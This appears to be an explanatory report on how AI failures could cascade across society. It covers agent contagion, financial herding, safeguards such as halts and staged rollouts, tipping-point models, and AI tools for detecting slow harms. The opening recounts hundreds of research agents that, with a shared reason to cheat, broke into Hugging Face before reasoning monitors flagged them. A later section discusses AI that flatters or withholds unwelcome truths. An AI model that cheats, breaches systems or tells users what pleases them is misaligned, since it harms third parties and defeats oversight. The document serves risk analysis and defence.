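Hugging Face stopped the attack about two days after it escalated. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring first detected it. By then a large share of the agents had stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI's alert came almost 11 days after the first message on the main board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. OpenAI later found that its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but the company had not been using it on these tests.

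The attack shows that hundreds of agents can change course together within hours. But it lasted for days, so people could have stopped it if they had been watching. In that respect it was more like the slow harms whose early signs nobody connects than like the flash crash.

This case is weak evidence that agents could cause a failure across society. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single research model, and OpenAI had given them fewer safeguards than its public products have. They also had similar tasks and a common reason to cheat, which agents working for thousands of separate offices might not have. Some details are also uncertain, because METR relied on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long records and found that those agents made mistakes.

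### AI and financial markets

Financial firms already let programs trade with one another. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the financial system for the G20 group of large economies, warned that if many firms use the same AI models and data, their trades could become more correlated and worsen a fall in prices. In April 2025 the Bank of England said that AI trading systems might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

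Even a single investor's portfolio could be less diversified than it seems. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a system in which 21 agents build portfolios by different methods and review one another's work. If all of them run on one model, the paper warns, their errors could turn this variety of methods into "a single hidden bet". The danger is mainly in the reviews, because the agents use fixed mathematical methods to calculate the portfolios.

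There is some evidence against the idea that AI will make traders follow one another. In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, repeated classic herding experiments using language models instead of people. The models relied more than people had on their own information and less on what other traders did. But AI traders that ignore the crowd can still sell at the same moment if they run on the same model and read the same news.

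By August 2026 the FSB was more worried about cyberattacks. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned of a disorderly fall in markets and of risks from advanced AI. Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that Bailey also told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Randall (2026) reported in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* that American and Canadian regulators had also raised concerns about AI.

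Lai (2026) reported in October, in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, that the FSB has also published 12 sound practices for using AI. The FSB cannot enforce them, so national regulators would have to turn them into rules.

### What could stop a cascade

Each of the main safeguards has a cost, and some still need people to make them work:

| Safeguard | Main cost | Does it work without a person? |
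|---|---|---|
| Automatic halts | Legitimate work stops too | Yes, where stopping is safe |
| Rate limits | Delays at busy times | Yes |
| Isolation | Agents can do less together | Yes, if the barriers hold |
| Varied models | Buying and testing several systems | Yes, if their errors differ |
| Staged rollout | Slower updates, including security fixes | Partly |
| Agent identification | Administration and less privacy | Partly |
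| Liability | Legal costs and delays to useful products | No |

A rate limit should cover the total number of messages an agent sends. A cap on contacts alone might achieve little if the agent could send each contact hundreds of messages. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes that when the number of messages is fixed, adding contacts only spreads the same exposure among more of them.

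Isolation can fail without anyone noticing. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents and found that some supposedly separate runs could exchange information. Organisations therefore need to test their barriers regularly. Isolation can also be expensive. OpenAI tightened it after the attack and paused some of its training while it improved its safeguards. It says these measures caused significant costs and delays to its research.

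Screening messages is less drastic than blocking them. Xie and colleagues built software that splits each message into separate claims, blocks those that contradict established facts, and marks others as uncertain. The software prevented an error from taking over the final result in at least 89% of runs. Checking every uncertain claim takes time and computing power, so the software can concentrate on agents that many others rely on, such as supervisors.

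In a staged rollout, an organisation gives an update to a few users first and continues only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1% of the computers it eventually disabled, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staged rollouts can work automatically if software can detect the fault and stop the next stage.

But a small trial can miss a fault that spreads between agents. Suppose a new model would have an R of 2.5 if every agent used it, and older models resist the fault completely. R is then 0.25 when 10% of agents have the new model and 0.75 when 30% do, so any failure dies out. Above 40%, R exceeds 1, so a rollout could succeed in its first two stages and cause a cascade in the third. Testers would need to measure R during the early stages instead of waiting for a visible failure.

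Identification would give each agent a verifiable label naming the person or company responsible for it. Hugging Face still did not know which model was behind the attack when it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI made the connection four days later. A reliable label might have saved that time, but an agent using somebody else's credentials would be unlikely to show its own. Labels also wouldn't reveal when an honest agent is mistaken. The housing office's agents would have recognised the benefits office and still accepted its mistaken information.

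Liability makes companies pay for the harm their agents cause, which gives them a reason to adopt the other safeguards. It cannot stop a cascade that is under way, because courts act months or years later. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. That case has one obvious defendant, but if agents from 50 companies each contributed a little to a failure, a court might struggle to divide the blame, and the damage could exceed what the companies could pay.

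### When automatic halts do harm

A halt can cause the panic it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first trading day. It hit both again three days later, when it was open for less than half an hour. Many traders had apparently hurried to sell before a halt could trap them. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

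False alarms are another problem. If a company runs 10,000 agents, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of setting off a false alarm on a given day, it will have about ten unnecessary halts a day. Staff may respond by making the alarm less sensitive or restarting agents without looking closely. An attacker could also trigger halts on purpose to shut down a service.

Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face attack. But a cascade with ten-second steps could go through 180 steps in that time, so the company ultimately wants severe alerts to shut agents down automatically.

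Software can stop agents automatically, but a person usually has to decide when it is safe to restart them. A benefits office would need staff who could work out which decisions were wrong and whether the fault was gone. If it no longer had such staff, it would have to keep its agents off or restart them without knowing whether they would fail again.

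## Can slow erosion end in sudden collapse?

A benefits office can lose its assessors over ten years and notice no harm until its software fails and nobody else can do the work. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that a whole society could follow a similar path, with many small AI harms wearing down its resilience until a trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Kasirzadeh calls this the "accumulative" hypothesis and contrasts it with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster.

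The hypothesis matters because the optimists expect people to respond as a harm gets worse. If a society can stay fairly healthy until shortly before it collapses, people will find it hard to judge from the harm how much time they have left to correct it.

### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one. Then a chain of disasters begins:

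1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents and causes huge blackouts.
2. Financial markets, already unstable because of AI-driven manipulation, crash.
3. Protests and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful and divided for governments to restore order easily.
4. AI systems make worse mistakes in the turmoil, and healthcare and communications start to fail.
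5. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario is a thought experiment, not a forecast. If each of the last four steps had a 70% chance of following the one before, all four would follow the cyberattack only about 24% of the time. Other chains could lead to the same result, so this figure isn't an upper limit on the total risk.

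Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how fast COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but it gives little support to the claim that the damage would be permanent, since most economies were growing again within two years.

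In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call risks of this kind "unlikely to be existential, but [...] still extremely serious". They also object that Kasirzadeh's account relies heavily on attackers, whereas they worry about firms and governments simply pursuing their own interests. The scenario does rely heavily on attackers, but the hypothesis does not depend on them, because a storm or a faulty software update could also black out a weakened grid.

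A bigger problem is that Kasirzadeh does not specify the threshold beyond which a society would collapse. She suggests ways researchers might set it, such as expert judgement and continuous monitoring, but leaves its value to later work. Without a threshold, nobody can say whether a society that has absorbed twenty years of small harms is close to collapse.

### The simplest equation with a tipping point

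A short equation shows how a steady loss of support can produce a sudden collapse:

dx/dt = a + x − x³

Here x is the health of a system, a is the support it receives, such as money or training, and dx/dt is how fast x is changing. Positive values of x are healthy and negative ones are not. The x term is a feedback that makes good health sustain itself, as when skilled staff train recruits, and makes bad health worse. The −x³ term keeps health from rising or falling without limit.

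The system comes to rest where dx/dt = 0, or a = x³ − x. For positive x, the lowest value of x³ − x is about −0.385, at x = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. The healthy state therefore disappears if support falls below −0.385. By symmetry, the unhealthy state disappears only if support rises above +0.385. Between those two values both states are possible, and the system's history determines which one it is in.

| Support (a) | Health at rest (x) | Sudden loss of health that would tip it | Time to recover from a small shock |
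|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 5.3 |
| −0.39 | −1.16 | Already collapsed | – |

Recovery time here is how long a small shock takes to shrink by about 63%, in the model's own units.

When support has fallen to −0.30, more than three quarters of the way to the threshold, health is down by only about a fifth, but the shock needed to tip the system has shrunk by over half. At −0.38, a shock about a ninth of the original size is enough. A trigger works this way in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. An event that the system would once have survived easily destroys it, even though support has not yet crossed the threshold.

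Undoing the last cut would not reverse the collapse. If a government raised support from −0.39 back to −0.38, health would stay at about −1.15, because the unhealthy state is also stable at that level of support. Restoring all the original support would raise health only to −1. The system would recover only once support exceeded +0.385, which is more than it needed at any time before the collapse. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

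Shallow lakes are the standard natural example. Dakos (2011) explains in *Expecting the Unexpected* that underwater plants keep the water clear, which lets the plants grow. If too much fertiliser washes in, the plants die and the water turns murky, which stops new plants from growing. Reducing the fertiliser to just below the level that killed the plants does not bring them back.

Dakos also describes Caribbean coral reefs, which had suffered from overfishing and pollution for years. They seemed to recover after a hurricane in 1981, as they always had. But fishing had removed many of the fish that ate algae, so the reefs depended on sea urchins to eat it. A couple of years after the hurricane, a disease killed nearly all the urchins, algae took over, and the corals collapsed. Anyone who judged the reefs by their apparent recovery from the hurricane would have thought them safe.

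Nobody has shown that institutions that depend on AI follow this equation. It reduces health to one number and assumes that support only declines, whereas a real government can anticipate trouble and spend more. Even lakes often don't fit the equation. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined two groups of plankton in each of nine lakes, and only 4 of the 18 records looked like a true tipping point. The equation shows that sudden, lasting collapse can follow slow erosion, but not how likely that is.

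### Slow recovery as a warning

The last column of the table suggests a way to detect danger early. As support declines, the system takes longer to recover from small shocks, a pattern scientists call critical slowing down. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) compares the system to a ball in a well. As the sides get shallower, the ball rolls back more slowly after each push.

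Slow recovery is visible in ordinary records. Each measurement resembles the previous one more closely because the effects of the last shock have not worn off, and the swings get wider as the effects of successive shocks add up. In the example, if x were measured every half unit of time, the correlation between consecutive readings would rise from 0.37 at a = 0 to 0.91 at a = −0.38.

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) proposed in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that signals of an approaching transition might appear in many kinds of system, including ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. Such signals would be especially useful for institutions, because they can be measured without knowing the equations that govern an institution.

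Several experiments support the idea. In *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (2010), researchers gradually worsened conditions for laboratory populations of water fleas. Before dying out, these populations showed signs of recovering more slowly from disturbances, while populations kept in constant conditions showed no such signs. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers added predatory fish to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

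Researchers have also used the signals to prevent a change. *Time scale of resilience loss* describes how they fertilised Peter Lake in Michigan in 2015 to cause an algal bloom, taking measurements every five minutes. Michael Pace and colleagues reported in 2017 that they stopped fertilising when the signals passed limits set in advance. The algae soon declined, while another lake that they kept fertilising had a large bloom. Optimists hope for something similar with AI, but the team controlled the cause of the harm and could stop it in a day.

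A warning can also come too late to be useful. Suppose support in the example falls by 0.02 a year, and small shocks normally fade within weeks. The healthy state then disappears after about 19 years. If auditors notice only when recovery takes twice as long as it did at the start, they will notice in about the fourteenth year, with under six years left. The benefits office described earlier needed eleven years to correct its harm. Faster change leaves less time. In laboratory tests of a heated device that can start to vibrate loudly, *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) found that the warning time shrank as the researchers changed the controls faster.

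### False alarms and misses

Dakos and colleagues reviewed about twenty years of studies and found that most early warning signals performed well. But researchers often choose a case because they already know it ended in collapse, which can make the signals look more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) demonstrated this with simulated populations that were not approaching any threshold. The records of those that collapsed by chance showed the same patterns as a real approach to a tipping point.

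The signals did much worse when O'Brien and colleagues included lakes that had not tipped, and most were no better than chance. One version of a machine-learning detector caught 92% of the approaching transitions in monthly data, but it also gave false alarms for 80% of the other records. Suppose a health ministry used an equally accurate detector on 100 hospitals, ten of which were approaching collapse. The detector would flag about 81 hospitals, only nine of them correctly. Another version gave fewer false alarms but caught only 12% of the transitions, so it would probably find just one of the ten hospitals.

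In a more recent test on honeybees, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared five hives that collapsed after a mite infestation with five that survived. The paper scored each warning signal by how well it separated the two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With temperatures taken every 20 minutes, the two standard signals scored 0.53 and 0.38. The simplest signal, a falling average temperature, did best at 0.66, but ten hives are too few to be sure.

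Proverbio and colleagues also simulated a declining colony and found that one year of data gave no lasting signal, while clear signals took about four years of frequent measurements to emerge. A hospital that tested its staff's unaided skills once a year would have only ten readings after a decade, far too few for this kind of statistics. It would learn more by checking whether the scores were falling.

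Some collapses give no such warning. A large enough shock can tip a system that is still far from its threshold. *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) found no evidence that recovery slows before seizures. Titus and Gelbaum (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describe systems that recover faster before they tip, which is the opposite of the usual signal. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several variables, the signals may emerge only very close to the threshold.

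Collapse is harder still to foresee when systems are connected. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) modelled one system that can push another over its threshold, and found cases where the first gave a warning but the second did not. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, hospitals depend on power grids in this way, so a hospital could monitor itself carefully and still get no warning of a collapse that began in the grid.

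### A power grid that has lost its crews

In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, and most customers had electricity again within about six hours. The attack would have done much more harm if the companies no longer had staff who could restore power manually.

A hypothetical grid company uses AI to control 120 substations remotely. It starts with 20 crews who can operate them by hand. The AI fixes ordinary faults within minutes, so the company gradually lets crews go, and customers notice only that the service has improved. Then a faulty update disables the remote controls and blacks out the whole region. Each crew can restore one substation an hour. After eight hours the batteries in the mobile phone masts run out, and the crews, unable to call one another, work half as fast.

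| Crews left | Hours to restore power |
|---|---|
| 20 | 6 |
| 15 | 8 |
| 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 2 | 112 |

Losing the first five crews adds two hours to the blackout, losing the next five adds eight, and losing five more adds 24. If the region's hospitals have fuel for 24 hours, they can get through the blackout when the company has ten crews but not when it has five. The fault is the same in every row, but as the company slowly came to depend on AI, it lost the spare crews that once made such a fault survivable.

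Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives a similar example, a highly optimised supply chain in which a minor disruption could cause rapid, widespread failure. Spare crews and spare stock look like waste in a normal year, so a company under pressure to cut costs is likely to remove them.

This kind of fragility can exist even if the tipping-point equation is false. The blackouts get longer without any point of no return. If the company went from five crews back to ten, its next blackout would last 16 hours instead of 40. Hysteresis would appear if the company had nobody left to train new crews, or if a disastrous blackout drove the last experienced people to resign.

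The company could run drills instead of searching its records for statistical signals. Dakos and colleagues describe the time a system takes to recover from a known disturbance as the most direct measure of slowing down, and a drill is such a disturbance. But a drill at one substation would take an hour whether the company had twenty crews or two, so it wouldn't reveal a shortage of crews. The company would have to rehearse a blackout of the whole region to find out how long its hospitals would be without power.

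## Can AI help societies notice and correct harms sooner?

A grid company can find its weaknesses through a rehearsal, but people have to notice a change spreading through thousands of offices from records. AI can read far more of those records than people can. Tom Davidson counts on this kind of help when he argues that societies can respond to gradual harms as they emerge. By late 2026 there was evidence that AI could help with most stages of correction, though it was much stronger for some stages than for others.

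### Reading a million conversations

AI companies hold detailed records of what people ask chatbots to do, but the records are private and too numerous for staff to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic has Claude read them instead:

1. Claude notes the topic of each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations on similar topics and discards groups that come from only a few accounts.
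3. Claude reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary. Another check removes any summary that contains private information.
4. The system sorts thousands of groups into broader categories for analysts to browse.

Clio assigned the right category to 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. An audit of results from 5,000 real conversations found no private data. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

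Analysts do not need to know in advance what to look for. Using Clio, they found a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam, although no single conversation revealed it. A slow harm might also emerge as a pattern across ordinary requests, and Sharma and colleagues looked for dependence on AI in this way. But a 6% error rate could hide a harm as rare as the severe distortions of belief they found, which occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. The 2024 analysis also left out business customers, so it would have missed a benefits office's use of AI.

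Anthropic uses the same system for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes the aim as understanding AI's economic effects early enough for policymakers to prepare. The early reports each covered about a week of conversations. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) switched to daily sampling, which can reveal changes quickly. Questions about tax, for example, were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before American tax returns were due, as on an average day in May.

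The June report also contains something close to a measure of dependence. People writing a blog post or article with Claude typically went back and forth with it 13 times in an ordinary chat, but gave it only one instruction in Claude Code, which works more independently. If that pattern spread to benefits decisions, a series like this could show it within weeks.

Anthropic also linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and felt their skills were growing in value. They may be right, but people who were losing skill without noticing could give the same answers. The respondents were also unusual, since about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

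Public databases collect reports of AI going wrong. The AI Incident Database has gathered more than a thousand cases since 2020, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development uses AI to search the news for others. Both cover only events that somebody has reported, so they would probably miss the retirement of a benefits office's last experienced assessor.

### Outside access to company data

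The companies that sell AI also have the best data on how it is used. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from publishing this data, even when publication would serve the public.

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports early results, including a Stanford University group's finding that people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people will adopt AI most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. But the definition of consequential work is broad, and people set the direction themselves in nearly three quarters of conversations.

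Anthropic's contracts left the researchers free to publish inconvenient findings, but Anthropic chose the partners and can decide whether to run the programme again. The researchers saw only the categories Claude produced and the percentage of conversations in each. A badly worded question could produce misleading categories, and nobody could read the conversations to check. Anthropic's own staff revise their questions over several weeks to deal with this problem. The outside researchers could not, because every new set of results needed a privacy review. They practised instead on a public collection of chats, which turned out to be quite different from the ones they were studying. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run.

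A law could make researchers' access to data less dependent on companies' goodwill. Since October 2025, the European Union has required the largest online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers non-public data for studying risks to society. Extending that duty to AI companies would let researchers get data without an invitation, though Claude's categories would still be hard to check.

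### How AI forecasters compare with people

A reliable forecast could start the political argument about a harm before it grows. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked slightly higher than the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites.

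The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how superforecasters would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but it also raises a fair question about whether AI systems merely copy the markets. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

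A live contest avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead was 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. The best AI systems are therefore now about as good as excellent human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions, and they cost a government much less to consult.

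Correcting a slow harm requires other kinds of forecast. A minister deciding whether offices should keep their assessors would want to know how many wrongful refusals to expect in each case. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions when researchers tested it about a year earlier. The researchers were preparing a new test but did not yet know how much AI had improved.

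Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead the minister. Offices that keep assessors might make fewer mistakes because they have more money. Forcing a poor office to keep them would then achieve less than the forecast suggested. Researchers plan to use Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test whether AI can tell causation from correlation. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which nobody can do with a country's benefits system.

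Forecasters have also been unusually bad at predicting AI itself. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters, human and AI, gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. In November, AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A government that relied on such forecasts would probably overestimate how long it had to act.

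### Helping people agree

The best-known experiment on AI and agreement tested the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes the tests, which had 5,734 participants. Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. One language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. A program then used the predicted rankings to pick a winner, as if the members had voted. The members criticised the winning statement, and the AI revised it.

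About 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, who were members of the public, not professionals. Many participants also changed their views, leaving the groups less divided. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that the rounds of criticism increased approval, even after accounting for the extra time people spent. But after those rounds, the statements gave minority views more weight than their numbers justified. That might reassure people who expect to be outvoted, but the majority could reasonably object.

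Approval of a statement may also conceal disagreement. Claimants might all endorse the sentence "human judgement matters" while disagreeing about whether it justifies a six-week wait. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) draws on several critics to argue that people must be able to trace and contest how a system has represented them.

A larger trial took place in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents proposed about 4,000 ideas for the area's next 25 years and cast more than a million votes on them. AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit helped to analyse the results. More than half the ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. But residents could approve as many ideas as they liked without saying what they would give up to pay for them.

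An AI mediator can summarise thousands of opinions, but people still need time to read the summary. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants in existing systems have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper explores letting AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This would save time, but claimants who had not taken part might not accept the result, since it was by taking part that people in the Habermas Machine experiment changed their minds.

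None of these trials required a powerful participant to accept a loss. A region that saves money by automating could fully agree with a statement and still vote against paying for assessors.

### Drafting laws and sorting responses

Governments have successfully used AI for paperwork. British officials built a tool called Consult to sort replies to public consultations. In 2025 it organised more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

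Evidence that AI speeds up lawmaking itself is much weaker. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates approved an office that would use AI to draft and review laws, and officials forecast that this would make lawmaking up to 70% faster. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini and wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days.

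Drafting is rarely the slowest part of making a law or regulation. European lawmakers took 32 months to agree on the AI Act after the Commission published a complete draft. Regulators also have to defend their rules in court, so a rule written in a hurry could take longer to enforce than one written slowly if an official overlooked a false claim in it.

### Finding and patching software flaws

AI can fix flaws in software faster than it can fix almost any other problem a society faces. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152.

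Outside competitions, the people who maintain software have to read the reports that AI generates. In January 2026, the team behind curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after receiving many poor AI-written ones. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports it received in 2025 described a real vulnerability. Once a flaw is fixed, users must still install the patch, and companies that rush to do so can cause outages. This risk drew attention during the failures of November 2026.

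Software is also an easy case, because engineers can test whether a repair works and copy it to every computer. But if an office has lost its assessors, each replacement has to learn the job separately. AI might shorten the training by setting practice claims and explaining mistakes, as long as it did not decide the claims for the trainees.

### Which stage limits the speed

Making one stage faster can never save more time than that stage takes:

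time saved = length of stage × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up).

Compare the benefits office's eleven-year correction with that of a harm that auditors detect within a year but politicians argue about for five.

| Years needed | Harm that is hard to detect | Harm that is hard to agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 | 1 |
| Agreement | 2 | 5 |
| Enactment | 1 | 1 |
| Taking effect | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |
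| Total if AI makes detection ten times faster | 7.4 | 10.1 |

If the last people able to teach the work leave after nine years, faster detection allows the harm to be corrected in time at the office where it was hard to detect, but not at the other office. Making enactment ten times faster as well would cut the other office's total time to 9.2 years, which is still slightly too late. Also shortening the political argument by a fifth would save another year, which would be enough.

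Davidson's optimism is therefore reasonable for harms that go uncorrected mainly because nobody has noticed them. But better AI may also lead offices to automate sooner. If the last teachers left after seven years instead of nine, even 7.4 years would be too long.

### The same tools in other hands

Companies that want to keep a harmful practice can use AI too. It can analyse data to find flaws in an unwelcome study, draft amendments and write to legislators. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that the broadband industry had funded a campaign responsible for about 8.5 million of them. Language models can now word every fake comment differently, which makes such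 a campaign harder to recognise.

Opponents of a correction also have an easier task. Because reformers must get through every stage, opponents need only delay one until it is too late to correct the harm. If AI makes both sides equally productive, it may therefore help the opponents more. They might begin by trying to control the research, which is largely how the leaded petrol industry delayed action for decades.

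### Whether AI would tell people unwelcome truths

All these tools depend on AI that reports bad news accurately. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson considers a future in which companies know how to make truthful AI but choose not to sell it, so no AI warns anyone when a catastrophe approaches. Customers may dislike a hard truth even if it would help them later, and sales depend on their immediate reaction. A truthful model might also embarrass its developer, and governments might prefer models that justified their policies. If a company deceived itself about what it was selling, its own staff would have no truthful AI to consult.

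Davidson doubts that market pressures work so strongly against truthful AI. Companies need AI to be accurate where customers can check it, and that accuracy might carry over to other subjects. Employees would have strong reasons to want honest answers, and a company could keep a truthful model for internal use. He concludes that the scenario is coherent but not a major threat.

His reply about checking is weakest for slow harms. A programmer finds out within minutes that code does not run, while a manager whose AI adviser says automation will not erode her staff's skills may need ten years to find out otherwise. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery at once, but they might not notice a model that was slightly too reassuring about the distant future.

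### Relying on AI to check AI

People may also have to rely on AI to check AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as its employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees have built tools to keep track of the agents and now rely on those tools.

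If Claude tends to overlook some kind of harm, it will probably also overlook it when analyzing its own conversations. Comparing its results with human records can expose such errors. METR, one of the three outside groups in Anthropic's pilot, compared Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks would take with times recorded in an earlier study of developers, and found that the two were correlated. A benefits regulator could do something similar if it kept people who were able to judge claims and had them judge a random sample without seeing the software's answer.

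The difficulty is greater between rival countries. Davidson imagines one country's AI trying to confirm that another country's AI will keep an agreement. The first AI would have to inspect the second's training data and code, but the second country might refuse for fear that the first AI would pass on its secrets. Somebody would have to inspect the first AI as well to allay that fear.

### Who would build the tools, and when

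Early detection benefits people who have not paid for it, so companies have little reason to provide enough of it. A vendor can more easily sell a benefits office software that shortens its queue than software that might show that the first purchase was a mistake. Governments or charities would probably have to pay for detection, or a levy on AI companies could fund it, much as fees from financial firms fund Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The regulator would still need staff who could question the results, as well as access to company data, and these would probably cost more than the computing.

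Some tools have arrived in time to be useful, but few were ready before AI use spread. Anthropic published Clio two years after ChatGPT's release and began sampling conversations daily only in 2026, so its records don't cover how people worked before they had chatbots. Better AI cannot later recover measurements that nobody took. But an office that starts measuring early enough may have to fund several years of tests that find nothing wrong.
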